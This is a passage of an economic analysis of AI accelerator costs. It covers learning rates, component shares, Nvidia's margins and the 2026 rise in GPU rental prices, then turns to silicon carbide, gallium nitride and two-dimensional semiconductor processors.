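learning rate = 1 − 2^(−0.44) = 26%

An illustrative calculation from Epoch AI's growth rates, not a published learning rate, gives AI accelerators a learning rate close to that of solar modules (about 24%) and well below those of transistors (44%) and DRAM (38%). Accelerators get cheaper quickly mainly because the total capacity ever sold doubles about every nine months.

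The result changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Yearly growth in capacity sold | Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Exponent | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 49% | 0.44 | 26% |
| 2.5-fold | 36% (low end of the interval) | 0.34 | 21% |
| 2.5-fold | 66% (high end of the interval) | 0.55 | 32% |
| 2.5-fold | 33% (with both changes to prices and speeds) | 0.31 | 19% |
| 3.3-fold | 49% | 0.33 | 21% |
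| 3.6-fold | 49% | 0.31 | 19% |

The last row uses the growth of Epoch AI's 24 chips from 2023 to 2025, the same years as the price-performance trend. The 2.5-fold figure mostly describes later sales, so combining it with price data from 2023 probably overstates the learning rate. A learning rate of around 20% is a reasonable reading of the same evidence.

The timing of the improvement also fits an experience curve badly. Production grew fastest in 2023, when capacity sold rose about sixfold. With an exponent of 0.44, that growth should have roughly doubled price-performance in a year, but price-performance hardly changed. The large improvement came later, when production was growing more slowly. Factories may well have got better at making H100s in 2023, but buyers were competing for a limited supply, so Nvidia had little reason to pass on any savings.

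### Why three years are not enough

Epoch AI's series contains 12 quarterly points and one large jump, which coincided with the arrival of Nvidia's new Blackwell design. Blackwell chips may have been better value because TSMC and Nvidia had learned from making millions of H100s, because Nvidia had spent several more years on research, or because a new competitor's chips put pressure on Nvidia's prices. All of these things happened over the same three years, and with only one jump in the data, a regression cannot separate their effects.

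Measuring production by computing capacity makes the problem worse, because a faster chip raises both price-performance and capacity. Suppose a company sells a million chips every year at the same price, and each year's chip is 50% faster than the last. The price per unit of performance falls by a third a year, and the cumulative capacity sold eventually grows by about 50% a year. Sahal's identity then gives an exponent of 1 and a learning rate of 50%, although the company never makes more chips per year and all the improvement comes from design.

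A better test would follow one design over time, as Irwin and Klenow did with DRAM. Epoch AI's data hardly allow this, because every chip except the H100 has a single price for its whole life. After inflation, the H100's price fell by about 18% between late 2023 and late 2025, while the total number sold grew from 0.9 million to 4.3 million. That is a fall of about 9% for each doubling of the total sold, compared with the 20% Irwin and Klenow found within a generation of memory chips. But they estimated costs, while the H100 figure is based on a price that Epoch AI assumed would decline slightly, so Nvidia's production costs may have fallen by much more or much less.

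Changes in what people buy can also look like learning. In Epoch AI's table, spending moved from the H100 to the GB200 and then to the GB300, and average price-performance rose each time. Part of the rise reflects better technology, but some reflects how quickly customers could buy the new chips. If the GB200 had been available a year earlier, the average would have risen sooner without anyone having learned more.

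With only three years of data, the error formula of Lafond and colleagues gives a wide range of future prices. For a forecast five years ahead, the part of the formula that depends on the horizon and the length of the record is 17.5, about three times its value for DRAM. If accelerator prices were as regular as those of solar modules, which is a generous assumption, the median price of a given amount of performance after five years would be 14% of today's, with a 95% range of about 3% to 55%. Even this range may be too narrow, because Lafond and colleagues tested the formula with six years of data rather than three.

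If performance per dollar follows a time trend, it will keep rising by 49% a year even if the growth of AI spending slows, and will reach about 7.3 times its current level in five years. If it follows an experience curve with an exponent of 0.44, slower growth in capacity would slow it down. With capacity growing by 50% a year rather than 150%, performance per dollar would rise by only about 19% a year and reach 2.4 times its current level in five years.

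## What makes up the price of AI compute, and why did rents rise in 2026?

The parts inside an accelerator account for about a twentieth of what a customer pays to rent it. The rest covers the designer's profit, the equipment around the chip, the building, the electricity and the cloud provider's own costs and profit. Memory is by far the most expensive part. The logic die, which most proposed new materials would replace, makes up about an eighth of the cost of the parts. Rents can also change when costs don't. The price of one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100 rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, although the chip was more than three years old and its successors offered more performance per dollar.

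### The parts inside the package

Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on each kind of component by multiplying the cost per chip by the number of chips made each quarter.

| Component | Share, early 2024 | Share, late 2025 | Range if only this cost is uncertain | Range if all costs are at extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 52% | 63% | 60–67% | 54–73% |
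| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% | 11–19% | 9–22% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% | 10–16% | 9–19% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | 8–10% | 7–12% |

The ranges are for late 2025, when the shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The wider range puts one component at one end of its 90% interval and all the others at the opposite end, which is unlikely. Even then, memory stays above half of the total and logic below a fifth.

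Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Newer chips have much more memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* lists 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for Nvidia's B300, the processor in its GB300 systems, and 141 for the H200. The H100 has 80. The B300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but about 2.5 times the computing performance, excluding 4-bit arithmetic, so the price per gigabyte would have to fall by about 30% to keep the cost of memory per calculation the same.

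More output ought to make HBM cheaper, since it is a form of DRAM, which has a learning rate of 38%. But HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for factory space, so a shortage of one pushes up the price of the other. The HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but those figures combine price and quantity, so they can't be used to calculate a learning rate.

Packaging looks more like a conventional learning curve. CoWoS, the process TSMC uses for nearly all high-end accelerators, could handle 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A new version for Nvidia's Blackwell chips had low yields at first. TSMC fixed the main problem with a mask change by late 2024, and yields kept improving through 2025. These gains matter because a failed package also ruins the memory and logic dies attached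 to it. Raising the packaging yield from 90% to 98%, for example, would cut the total cost of components by about 7%, a slightly larger saving than halving the price of logic dies would bring.

Building more accelerators does little to make their logic dies cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025 and 87% of TSMC's packaging capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced logic capacity. Apple alone probably used more of the newest wafers than all four together. Doubling accelerator production would raise total output of advanced logic by about a tenth, and most of the manufacturing experience would still come from phones and other processors.

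The component estimates don't show directly whether suppliers cut their prices, because Epoch AI assumes a constant price for each type of wafer over the two years, such as $17,500 for a 5-nanometre logic wafer and $12,000 or $17,000 for packaging, depending on the version. Changes in the shares reflect changes in the chips' contents and in yields.

### From the chip to an hour of computing

The designer's margin is several times larger than the cost of the parts. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, which ended on 25 October 2026, with $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Its gross margin that quarter was 74.8%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so each dollar of sales cost the company about 25 cents to supply. The margin on a B200 alone is higher, at around 80%, probably because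 the company-wide figure includes servers and other products with lower margins.

Higher output does not in itself reduce this margin, which depends on competition and scarcity. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, yet it still kept three-quarters of each dollar before research and other overheads. It expects a margin of 71 to 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That drop could come from a 12% cut in prices at the same cost, or from a 13% rise in costs at the same prices. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion within the quarter, so it is buying far ahead of its sales.

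The next part of the price is the server and the network that links the chips. Their makers gain experience, but servers also contain ordinary memory. By early 2026 that memory cost four to five times as much as a year earlier, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. SemiAnalysis also found that server makers raised their prices by much more than the cost of parts had risen, to protect their margins.

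Data centre space is still hard to find, even though developers have built more of it. In the main markets that the property company CBRE follows, construction set a record in the first half of 2026, yet only 1.4% of capacity was vacant, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. Power, fibre connections and local approvals limit where developers can build.

Electricity is a modest cost. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300 chips, or 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the supporting equipment. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, each chip uses about 17 cents of electricity an hour. Getting a 50-megawatt power connection can be harder than covering the cost of the electricity.

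The table spreads the cost of a B200 over four years and compares it with the chip's April 2026 rent of $3.68 an hour, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The chip price of $32,000 assumes an 80% margin.

| Layer | Cost per B200 | Per hour | Share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $900 | 3 cents | 1% |
| Memory, packaging and other parts | $5,500 | 16 cents | 4% |
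| Nvidia's gross margin | $25,600 | 73 cents | 20% |
| Server, network, building, electricity, finance, idle hours and the provider's profit | | $2.77 | 75% |

The last row is what remains, and it varies with the rent. Some of it is profit. SemiAnalysis puts the typical annual percentage return on a large four- or five-year contract in the teens. Spreading the chip's cost over six years would shrink the first three rows by a third.

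### What a free logic die would save

If logic dies cost nothing, the average accelerator's components would cost about 13% less. The seller's margin would determine how much of this saving reached buyers. If Nvidia kept the same dollar margin on the B200, the price would drop about 3%, from $32,000 to $31,100, and a customer renting the chip would save about 3 cents an hour. If it kept the same percentage margin, the price would drop 14%, to $27,500. Google and Amazon would keep more of the saving on the chips they design themselves, because they do not pay Nvidia's margin.

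A better die could save far more than a cheaper one, because it spreads the cost of the memory, the packaging, the server and the building over more calculations. Suppose that a new material made the dies ten times as expensive and doubled the chip's performance:

| Case | Component cost | Price at the same dollar margin | Price per calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's B200 | $6,400 | $32,000 | 100% |
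| Free logic dies | $5,500 | $31,100 | 97% |
| Dies cost ten times as much, performance doubles | $14,500 | $40,100 | 63% |
| The same, with twice the memory | $17,700 | $43,300 | 68% |

Each calculation becomes about a third cheaper, even though the chip costs more, because the margin falls. If the margin stayed at 80%, the chip in the third row would sell for $72,500, and each calculation would cost 13% more than today.

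Memory supply could also limit the benefit. If HBM is scarce and a chip that is twice as fast needs twice as much of it, makers can build only half as many chips, and total computing capacity stays the same. A better logic die then helps only if it needs less memory per calculation, or if customers have work that memory doesn't limit. A power shortage, by contrast, makes a more efficient chip more valuable. Halving the electricity a chip needs would save about 8 cents an hour at the price assumed above, but a data centre short of power could run nearly twice as many chips.

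### Why rents rose

Rents had been falling for more than two years before they began to rise. In 2023 an H100 cost $8 an hour for customers who could find one, and by October 2024 several resale markets offered it for under $2 (Cheah, 2024, *$2 H100s*). Most observers expected the fall to continue once data centres installed Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming that a GPU would stay useful for six years.

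The price of a one-year H100 contract fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, it had passed $2 by late January 2026 and was $2.35 in March. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

Rents rose mainly because demand grew. AI coding agents work through long tasks in many steps and use far more computing than a chatbot answering a question. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later. Image and video generators and freely downloadable models added to demand. Much of this work runs well on an H100, so these older chips stayed in use when newer ones arrived.

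Supply could not grow quickly. By March, customers had reserved all the capacity due to open before August or September. AI laboratories renewed their existing clusters, so those chips did not return to the market. More expensive memory also caused a jump in server prices, which led some operators to delay or cancel new installations.

Prices stayed volatile in the autumn. On the trading platform Ornn, the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). Companies that could not get enough newer chips were turning to the H100. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17 to 21% from 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. In the most recent figures, the implied rental price of the B200 rose 4.7% while that of the B300 fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU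 Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Date | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | | | | One-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | | | | One-year contracts |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | | Ornn rental price |
| 1 October 2026 | $4.50 | $5.40 | $8.50 | $9.50 | Nebius on-demand list price |
| 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | | | | Index of completed rentals |
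| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 | Implied rental price |

At the end of November, H200 rents rose by 14.7% in a week while B300 rents fell by 5.7%, possibly because buyers expected more B300s to arrive. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. US export controls may have contributed, since Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. If the surplus lasts, it would lower rents as new supply did in 2024, but a few weeks of reports are too little evidence that it will.

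### Why published rents disagree

The rows in the table come from different price series. In mid-October, advertised H100 rates were 29% above the index of completed rentals. That index gives more weight to large rentals and adjusts for unusual prices, while the advertised figure was the median of 36 listings from 34 providers, according to EconoTimes. The median counts each listing equally, no matter how many customers rent at that price. Large customers usually negotiate, and SemiAnalysis notes that contracts of three months or more often require customers to prepay about 25%.

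Advertised prices also change late. Providers of on-demand chips usually keep the price fixed while the share of chips in use varies, and change it only when that share gets very high or very low. From October 2025 to January 2026 the typical on-demand range for an H100 stayed at $2.20 to $3.00. In February there were no on-demand H100s left to rent. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which combines prices from many clouds with surveys of contracts, went from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March and missed the 38% rise in one-year contract prices. The index gives the largest clouds more weight, rejects implausible jumps and blends in new survey results gradually, which makes it steadier but slower to change.

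The one-year contract price moves more than the average price paid because it is set by buyers who need chips at short notice and have not already secured them, while laboratories with four- or five-year contracts keep paying the old rate. Long contracts do not always come at a discount. Data from the price tracker Silicon Data showed that some companies were paying more than the on-demand rate to guarantee future access, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

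SemiAnalysis also sells its price data and arranges some rentals. It therefore has direct knowledge of deals that never appear in public listings, but it also stands to gain from a busy market. In March it forecast that rents were more likely to rise than fall, and this has held up for the newer chips, though less clearly for the H100.

### Rising rents and improving chips

A simple model explains how rents can rise while chips improve. Let Q be the computing capacity available to rent, measured in H100-equivalents, and p the hourly rent for each one. Customers want

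quantity = A × p^(−ε)

where A is the strength of demand and ε is the percentage by which usage falls when the rent rises by 1%. In any given month Q is almost fixed, because operators ordered the chips and buildings long before. The rent therefore settles where demand equals Q:

p = (A/Q)^(1/ε)

The cost of making a chip does not appear in this equation. If A doubles while new chips raise Q by 50%, the rent rises 33% with ε at 1 and 78% with ε at 0.5. SemiAnalysis describes demand as fairly insensitive to price for now, because AI tools can be worth many times what they cost to run. With ε at 0.5, demand outgrowing capacity by about 18% would be enough to produce the rise in H100 contract prices.

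Better chips lower rents only by adding to Q, which takes time. Meanwhile, a new chip that does 2.5 times the work of an H100 can rent for about 2.5 times as much, and its owner keeps the gain from its lower cost per calculation, though Nvidia may take some of that gain by charging more for the chip. A B200 has roughly 2.5 times the performance of an H100. It rented for 2.1 times as much on 7 September and 3.2 times as much on 28 November. If the two sets of prices are comparable, the B200 went from being 18% cheaper per calculation to 29% more expensive.

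This is a problem for any forecast that uses price as a stand-in for cost. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis' range for one-year H100 contracts was $3.05 in the first half of 2023. If the trend is measured from then to October 2025, rents fall by 21% a year and reach 54 cents five years later. If it is measured to March 2026, they fall by only 8% a year and reach $1.51 five years later. The five extra months of data nearly triple the forecast, although the cost of making an H100 had not risen by nearly that much.

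An experience curve fitted during a shortage makes technical progress look slower than it is. One fitted while a shortage eases makes progress look faster than it is, as happened with solar modules when polysilicon became cheap after 2008. Fitting a curve to H100 rents, which fell from $8 to under $2 in about a year, would give an absurdly high learning rate for a chip whose design had not changed.

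Rent is still the right figure for working out what a budget buys now. At one-third utilisation, $100 million spent on one-year H100 contracts bought about 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the October 2025 rate and 5.1 × 10^25 at the March 2026 rate. For a longer forecast, it is safer to apply an experience curve to production cost and make a separate assumption about margins. The price would remain uncertain even with a perfect cost forecast, since a fall in the margin from 80% to 60% would halve the price.

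## How fast have chips made from other semiconductors become cheaper?

Silicon carbide substrates, the blank wafers on which makers build one kind of power chip, became about 31% cheaper between 2020 and 2024. That is roughly 16% per doubling of cumulative production, close to the 17% recorded for laser diodes and far below the 38% for DRAM. Neither product computes (power chips switch electric currents and laser diodes emit light), but both are sold in volume, so they are evidence of how costs change outside silicon. Overcapacity caused part of the fall in silicon carbide prices and helped bankrupt the largest substrate maker in 2025. Gallium nitride, another material for power chips, avoids much of the expense because makers can grow it on silicon wafers in existing factories.

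### Why silicon carbide is expensive

Silicon carbide (SiC) withstands higher voltages and temperatures than silicon and wastes less power when it switches a current. Electric cars use it between the battery and the motor, and solar plants and data-centre power supplies use it too. Chipmakers start with a substrate, a thin disc cut from a single crystal, and grow a purer layer of the same material on top. They build the chips in this epitaxial layer.

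Makers pull silicon crystals a metre or more long out of molten silicon in a few days. Silicon carbide does not melt at ordinary pressure, so they heat silicon carbide powder above 2,000°C until it turns to vapour and settles on a small seed crystal. Growing a crystal a few centimetres long takes about a week. The material has more than 200 possible crystal structures, and small changes in temperature can produce the wrong one, according to the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. Uneven heat also strains the crystal and misaligns rows of atoms. The finished crystal is very hard and brittle, so cutting and polishing it is slow and wafers often crack.

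If harmful defects are scattered at random, the share of chips without any is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of a chip. A chip 5 millimetres across has an area of 0.25 square centimetres. With two defects per square centimetre, 61% of such chips work. With one, 78% work, and each working chip costs 22% less.

The substrate accounts for about 47% of the cost of a silicon carbide device and the epitaxial layer for another 23%, according to Frost & Sullivan's *Global and China's Silicon Carbide Power Semiconductor Device Market Industry Report* (2025). Halving the price of substrates would cut the cost of a device by a little under a quarter. The blank wafer adds little to the cost of advanced silicon chips, at on the order of $100 compared with the $17,500 that Epoch AI assumes for a finished 5-nanometre wafer.

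### Moving to larger wafers

Most silicon carbide substrates are 150 millimetres across ("six-inch"), but makers are moving to 200 millimetres ("eight-inch"). A 200-millimetre wafer has 1.78 times the area and yields about twice as many chips, because a smaller share of it is lost at the edge. It also fits some of the machines in factories that make silicon power chips. But a wider crystal grows more slowly, needs a more even temperature and is more likely to crack.

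A 200-millimetre wafer yields twice as many chips as a 150-millimetre one, but in 2024 the substrate cost of each chip was higher. In China the larger wafers sold for $3,000 to $4,000 at the end of 2023, $2,000 in the second quarter of 2024 and about $1,500 later that year, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. Even at $1,500 they were more than three times as expensive as the smaller wafers. Frost & Sullivan credits the larger size with halving unit costs, which would follow if the larger wafer cost no more than the smaller one. A chipmaker could still lower its total cost per chip by spreading its own processing costs over more chips.

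Device makers have nevertheless committed more than 175 billion yuan (about $24 billion) to 200-millimetre projects. Sales are also shifting to the larger wafers. Tianyu Semiconductor adds epitaxial layers to substrates, and its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* shows that its revenue from 200-millimetre wafers rose from 21 million to 198 million yuan in a year, while its revenue from 150-millimetre wafers fell from 456 million to 321 million.

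### Prices since 2020

The table combines three kinds of price. The world range comes from Frost & Sullivan and covers substrates of all sizes. The company averages come from the *Application Proof* that SICC, a Chinese substrate maker, filed to list its shares in Hong Kong. The dollar quotes for 150-millimetre wafers come from the trade press.

| Year | World price range (yuan) | SICC's average price (yuan) | Quotes for 150 mm wafers |
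|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4,400–6,400 | | |
| 2021 | 4,000–6,000 | | |
| 2022 | 3,600–5,600 | 5,110 | |
| 2023 | 3,300–5,300 | 4,798 | $1,500 from Wolfspeed, early in the year |
| 2024 | 2,700–4,700 | 4,185 (January to September) | Under $500 by mid-year, $400–450 by the fourth quarter |
| 2025 | 2,400–4,400 (estimate) | | About $400 or lower |

The midpoint of the world range fell from 5,400 yuan in 2020 to 3,700 in 2024, or 9% a year. Dividing the industry's yearly revenue by these midpoints gives sales of about 0.56 million wafers in 2020 and 2.4 million in 2024, which is growth of 44% a year. Sahal's identity turns the two rates into an experience curve:

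w = 0.0945/0.363 = 0.26

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−0.26) = 16%

This calculation is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the years chosen. The data for 2020 to 2023 give a learning rate of 13%, while the fall in 2024 alone implies 25%. The calculation also counts wafers regardless of size. If the average wafer had 20% more area in 2024 than in 2020, the learning rate per unit of area would be about 21%.

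### Overcapacity and the Wolfspeed bankruptcy

World sales of silicon carbide power devices grew from about $0.6 billion in 2020 to $3.2 billion in 2024, and manufacturers built factories expecting this growth to continue. Demand from electric-car makers then grew more slowly than capacity. The price of 150-millimetre substrates fell by nearly 30% during 2024, and by the middle of the year it was approaching Chinese makers' production cost, according to TrendForce's *Silicon Carbide Prices Drop by Nearly 30%* (2024). Through 2025 suppliers usually quoted around $400 or less per substrate, and some sold at close to cost, according to eeNews Europe's *SiC raw materials rise as 6 inch substrates face price war*.

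The price drop also hurt companies that held inventory. Tianyu Semiconductor wrote down its inventory by 315 million yuan in 2024, when its sales were 520 million yuan.

Wolfspeed, an American company formerly called Cree, had sold silicon carbide wafers since the early 1990s. It still had 33.7% of the substrate market in 2024, about twice the share of either of its main Chinese rivals, TanKeBlue and SICC, according to Techzine's *Chipmaker Wolfspeed files for bankruptcy but will remain operational*. But its costs were high, and its ambitious expansion plans depended on growing demand and a quick move to 200-millimetre wafers, according to TechInsights' *Commoditization Hits the SiC Industry* (2025). It had borrowed heavily to fund them, as Compound Semiconductor's *Wolfspeed Rejuvenated by restructuring* describes.

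Wolfspeed filed for bankruptcy protection on 30 June 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Wolfspeed Stock Soars After Filing for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2025). It kept its factories running and expected the restructuring to cut its debt by about 70%, or $4.6 billion. It completed the restructuring that September, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Wolfspeed in Successful Completion of Financial Restructuring* (2025).

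Chinese suppliers undercut Wolfspeed by two-thirds, even though Wolfspeed had the largest market share and one of the longest histories in the business. By the Boston Consulting Group's reasoning, those advantages should have given it the lowest costs. Newcomers can buy equipment that incorporates what earlier makers learned, and Irwin and Klenow found that memory makers learned a good deal from their rivals' output. Chinese makers have also had government subsidies.

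TrendForce's *China's Low-Cost SiC and Mature Chips Ignite Global Semiconductor Price War* (2025) compares Wolfspeed's price of $1,500 in early 2023 with Chinese offers of $500 or less two years later. By the wafer estimates above, cumulative production only about doubled in that time, so learning alone could explain the gap only if the learning rate were around 64%. SICC's average price was already about $680 in 2023, so most of the gap existed from the start, and buyers saved mainly by changing suppliers.

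### How much of the fall was learning?

SICC's accounts help to separate costs from margins. In 2022 the company spent 7.9% more on making its products than it earned from selling them. Its gross margin was 14.6% in 2023 and 25.5% in the first nine months of 2024. These figures cover all its products, but substrates made up at least about four-fifths of revenue. Applying these margins to the average substrate price gives a cost per wafer of about 5,500 yuan in 2022, 4,100 in 2023 and 3,100 in 2024. Cost fell by 43% over this period, while the price fell by 18%. The 2024 cost is about $430, which fits reports that prices below $500 were close to Chinese production costs.

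SICC made 71,000 wafers in 2022 and about 644,000 between the start of 2022 and September 2024. Its learning rate for cost would be about 16% if it had made no wafers before 2022, and 24% if it had made 100,000. That range includes the 20% that Irwin and Klenow found within a generation of memory chips, although SICC's costs also fell because it was producing at a larger scale.

Up to the autumn of 2024, then, SICC's costs were falling faster than its prices. This reversed in 2025, when its gross margin dropped from 24.6% to 9.7%, according to SICC's *Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. This drop means prices fell about 17% relative to costs. The company lost 208 million yuan that year, even with 128 million yuan of income that was mostly government grants. That income was nearly as large as its gross profit.

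SICC's gross margin then recovered to 22.86% in the first half of 2026, and prices were gradually stabilising, according to its *Interim Report 2026* (2026). If prices were no higher than in 2025, costs must have fallen by about 15% or more. Between 2024 and the first half of 2026, SICC's prices fell only about 2% more than its costs. Overcapacity seems to have made the price cuts happen earlier, but production costs eventually fell enough to justify most of them.

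Other makers may have done worse than SICC, which is one of the largest producers and has an advantage in large wafers. In June 2026 Chinese manufacturers were still cutting prices despite very thin margins, according to DIGITIMES's *How China's subsidized SiC boom is driving global prices to the floor*. In August Bamboo Works reported that SICC's sales had recovered but prices were still under pressure. Gross margins also leave out any help companies received to build their factories, so the full cost of a Chinese wafer may be higher than the accounts suggest.

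### A price forecast to 2030

In August 2025, Frost & Sullivan estimated that the midpoint of the price range would fall by 8% that year and 3% in 2026, and then stay level until 2030. The fall in 2025 was probably larger, since SICC's margins imply a drop of about 17% even if its costs did not fall. Frost & Sullivan also expected the substrate market to grow by 28% in 2025, but revenue from semiconductor materials fell by 17% at SICC, which had about a sixth of that market.

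A flat price looks odd given the expected growth in sales. The firm's revenue forecast implies that the industry would sell about 18 million wafers in 2030, over seven times as many as in 2024, and that cumulative production would rise nearly eightfold. With a learning rate of 16%, the midpoint price would fall to roughly 2,200 yuan, not 3,300.

The two forecasts are closer if wafers get larger. If the industry moved entirely from 150-millimetre to 200-millimetre wafers and the price per wafer stayed the same, the price per unit of area would drop by 44%, about the same as the fall the experience curve gives. So the choice between wafers and area as the unit of production matters more here than the choice of learning rate.

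### Gallium nitride on silicon

Gallium nitride power chips switch faster than silicon carbide ones but suit lower voltages, such as those in phone chargers and server power supplies. Makers mostly grow a layer of gallium nitride a few thousandths of a millimetre thick on a wafer of another material, usually silicon. Silicon wafers are cheap, and much of the work after the layer is grown can be done on the machines that make silicon chips. Radio chips for phone masts often use a silicon carbide substrate instead, which carries heat away better.

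Growing gallium nitride on silicon can bend or crack the wafer, because the two crystals have different atomic spacing and shrink by different amounts as they cool from about 1,000°C. Makers put layers between them to absorb the strain, but these layers take time to grow and limit how thick the gallium nitride can be.

The German chipmaker Infineon announced in September 2024 that it had made gallium nitride power chips on 300-millimetre wafers in an existing silicon factory. It said each wafer holds 2.3 times as many chips as a 200-millimetre one. If the larger wafer cost 50% more to process, each chip would be 35% cheaper. Infineon expects gallium nitride chips to eventually cost the same as comparable silicon ones. But access to silicon factories does not guarantee a profitable business. TSMC said in July 2025 that it would stop making gallium nitride chips by mid-2027.

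Making these chips in silicon factories lowers their starting cost but should also flatten the experience curve. If 70% of a chip's cost comes from mature silicon processing that no longer gets cheaper, and the other 30% comes from a new layer with a 20% learning rate, the first doubling of production cuts the total cost by only 6%. Silicon carbide makers started with much higher costs, but a larger share of those costs could fall.

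Limits on gallium exports threaten the supply of gallium nitride chips more than their cost, because the chips need very little gallium but cannot be made without it. China refines nearly all of the world's new gallium. It began requiring export licences in August 2023 and banned sales to the United States from December 2024 to November 2025. A gallium nitride layer 0.005 millimetres thick on a 200-millimetre wafer contains only about 0.8 grams of gallium, worth 80 cents at $1,000 a kilogram. Even if the growing process wasted four-fifths of the metal, the gallium would cost only $4 per wafer.

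### Laser diodes and LEDs

Laser diodes are the only compound-semiconductor devices among the 51 technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied. The data cover 12 years in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the devices were going into products such as CD players. The price fell by about 25% a year, more than twice as fast as the price of solar modules. But cumulative production grew about 2.3-fold a year, so the experience exponent is only 0.27, a learning rate of 17%.

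With these figures, the error formula gives a median price after five years of 33% of the starting price, with a 95% range of 8% to 134%, assuming cumulative production keeps more than doubling every year. If it grew by 30% a year instead, the median would be 70%.

The best-known price record for LEDs is a time trend. In 2000, Roland Haitz, a scientist at the American company Agilent, observed that the cost of a given amount of light from LEDs had been falling tenfold each decade, or about 21% a year. The learning rate also depends on how fast the amount of LED light sold was growing. It would be 21% if that amount doubled every year, and 33% if it grew by 50% a year.

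Haitz also found that the light from each LED package rose twentyfold per decade. Because the cost per unit of light fell tenfold over the same period, the price of a package roughly doubled. As with AI accelerators, each device became more expensive but delivered far more, so the trend reflects better designs as well as cheaper manufacturing.

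## Can anyone forecast the cost of processors built on new materials?

Nobody can yet fit an experience curve to a processor built on a new material, because no company has sold one in volume and there is no record of price or output. Forecasters can instead use engineering models, expert opinion and comparisons with earlier materials, but plausible inputs to these methods give answers that differ by a factor of hundreds. It is easier to work out what a new material would have to achieve to replace silicon in the working parts of a chip. If silicon accelerators keep improving by 49% a year, a challenger that starts ten times as expensive and doubles its cumulative production every year would never catch up.

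### Two-dimensional materials and nanotubes

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls the current through a channel. In almost all processors the channel is silicon. Very short channels leak current even when the switch is off, and silicon thin enough to stop the leak conducts poorly. Molybdenum disulfide, the most widely used two-dimensional (2D) material, forms sheets three atoms thick that still conduct well. 2D materials would replace the silicon channel and leave much of the rest of the chip unchanged.

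*A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors* (Ao, Zhou and colleagues, April 2025) describes a processor with 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors that runs standard 32-bit instructions. Earlier 2D circuits had a few hundred transistors. In a test of 900 inverters, the simplest logic circuits, about 99.8% worked. The processor handles one bit per clock cycle, so a 32-bit operation takes 32 cycles. At 1 kilohertz, it performs about 31 operations a second. An H100 performs up to 10^15 16-bit operations a second.

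*Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026) reviews the other 2D circuits. The largest is a stacked memory block of 6,144 transistors, with a yield of 98% in the first layer and 97% in the second. Others include a reprogrammable chip with about 4,000 transistors and a single-instruction computer with about 2,000. Yield drops quickly as researchers combine parts. Almost 80% of the modules in a 115-transistor processor from 2017 worked, but only a few percent of the complete processors did. A more recent team spent about 130 batches improving a 120-transistor design and got 96.5% of its arithmetic units, 79.5% of its control units and 61.5% of its latches (which store single bits) to work. If failures were independent, 47% of chips with one of each would work.

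The review also proposes a test for whether 2D transistors have overtaken silicon. They would have to match or beat it on at least three of five electrical measures at once, with gates shorter than 10 nanometres. No published 2D transistor has passed this test.

In June 2026 the Belgian research centre imec, working with the large manufacturers TSMC and ASML, presented 2D transistors on the 300-millimetre wafers that advanced factories use. *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (Semiconductor Today, 2026) reports that 94% of the transistors worked and that neighbouring gates were 50 nanometres apart, a spacing ASML describes as compatible with the most advanced nodes. *TSMC, ASML, and Imec target 2D chip mass production in Taiwan* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the three organisations are aiming for mass production there within five years.

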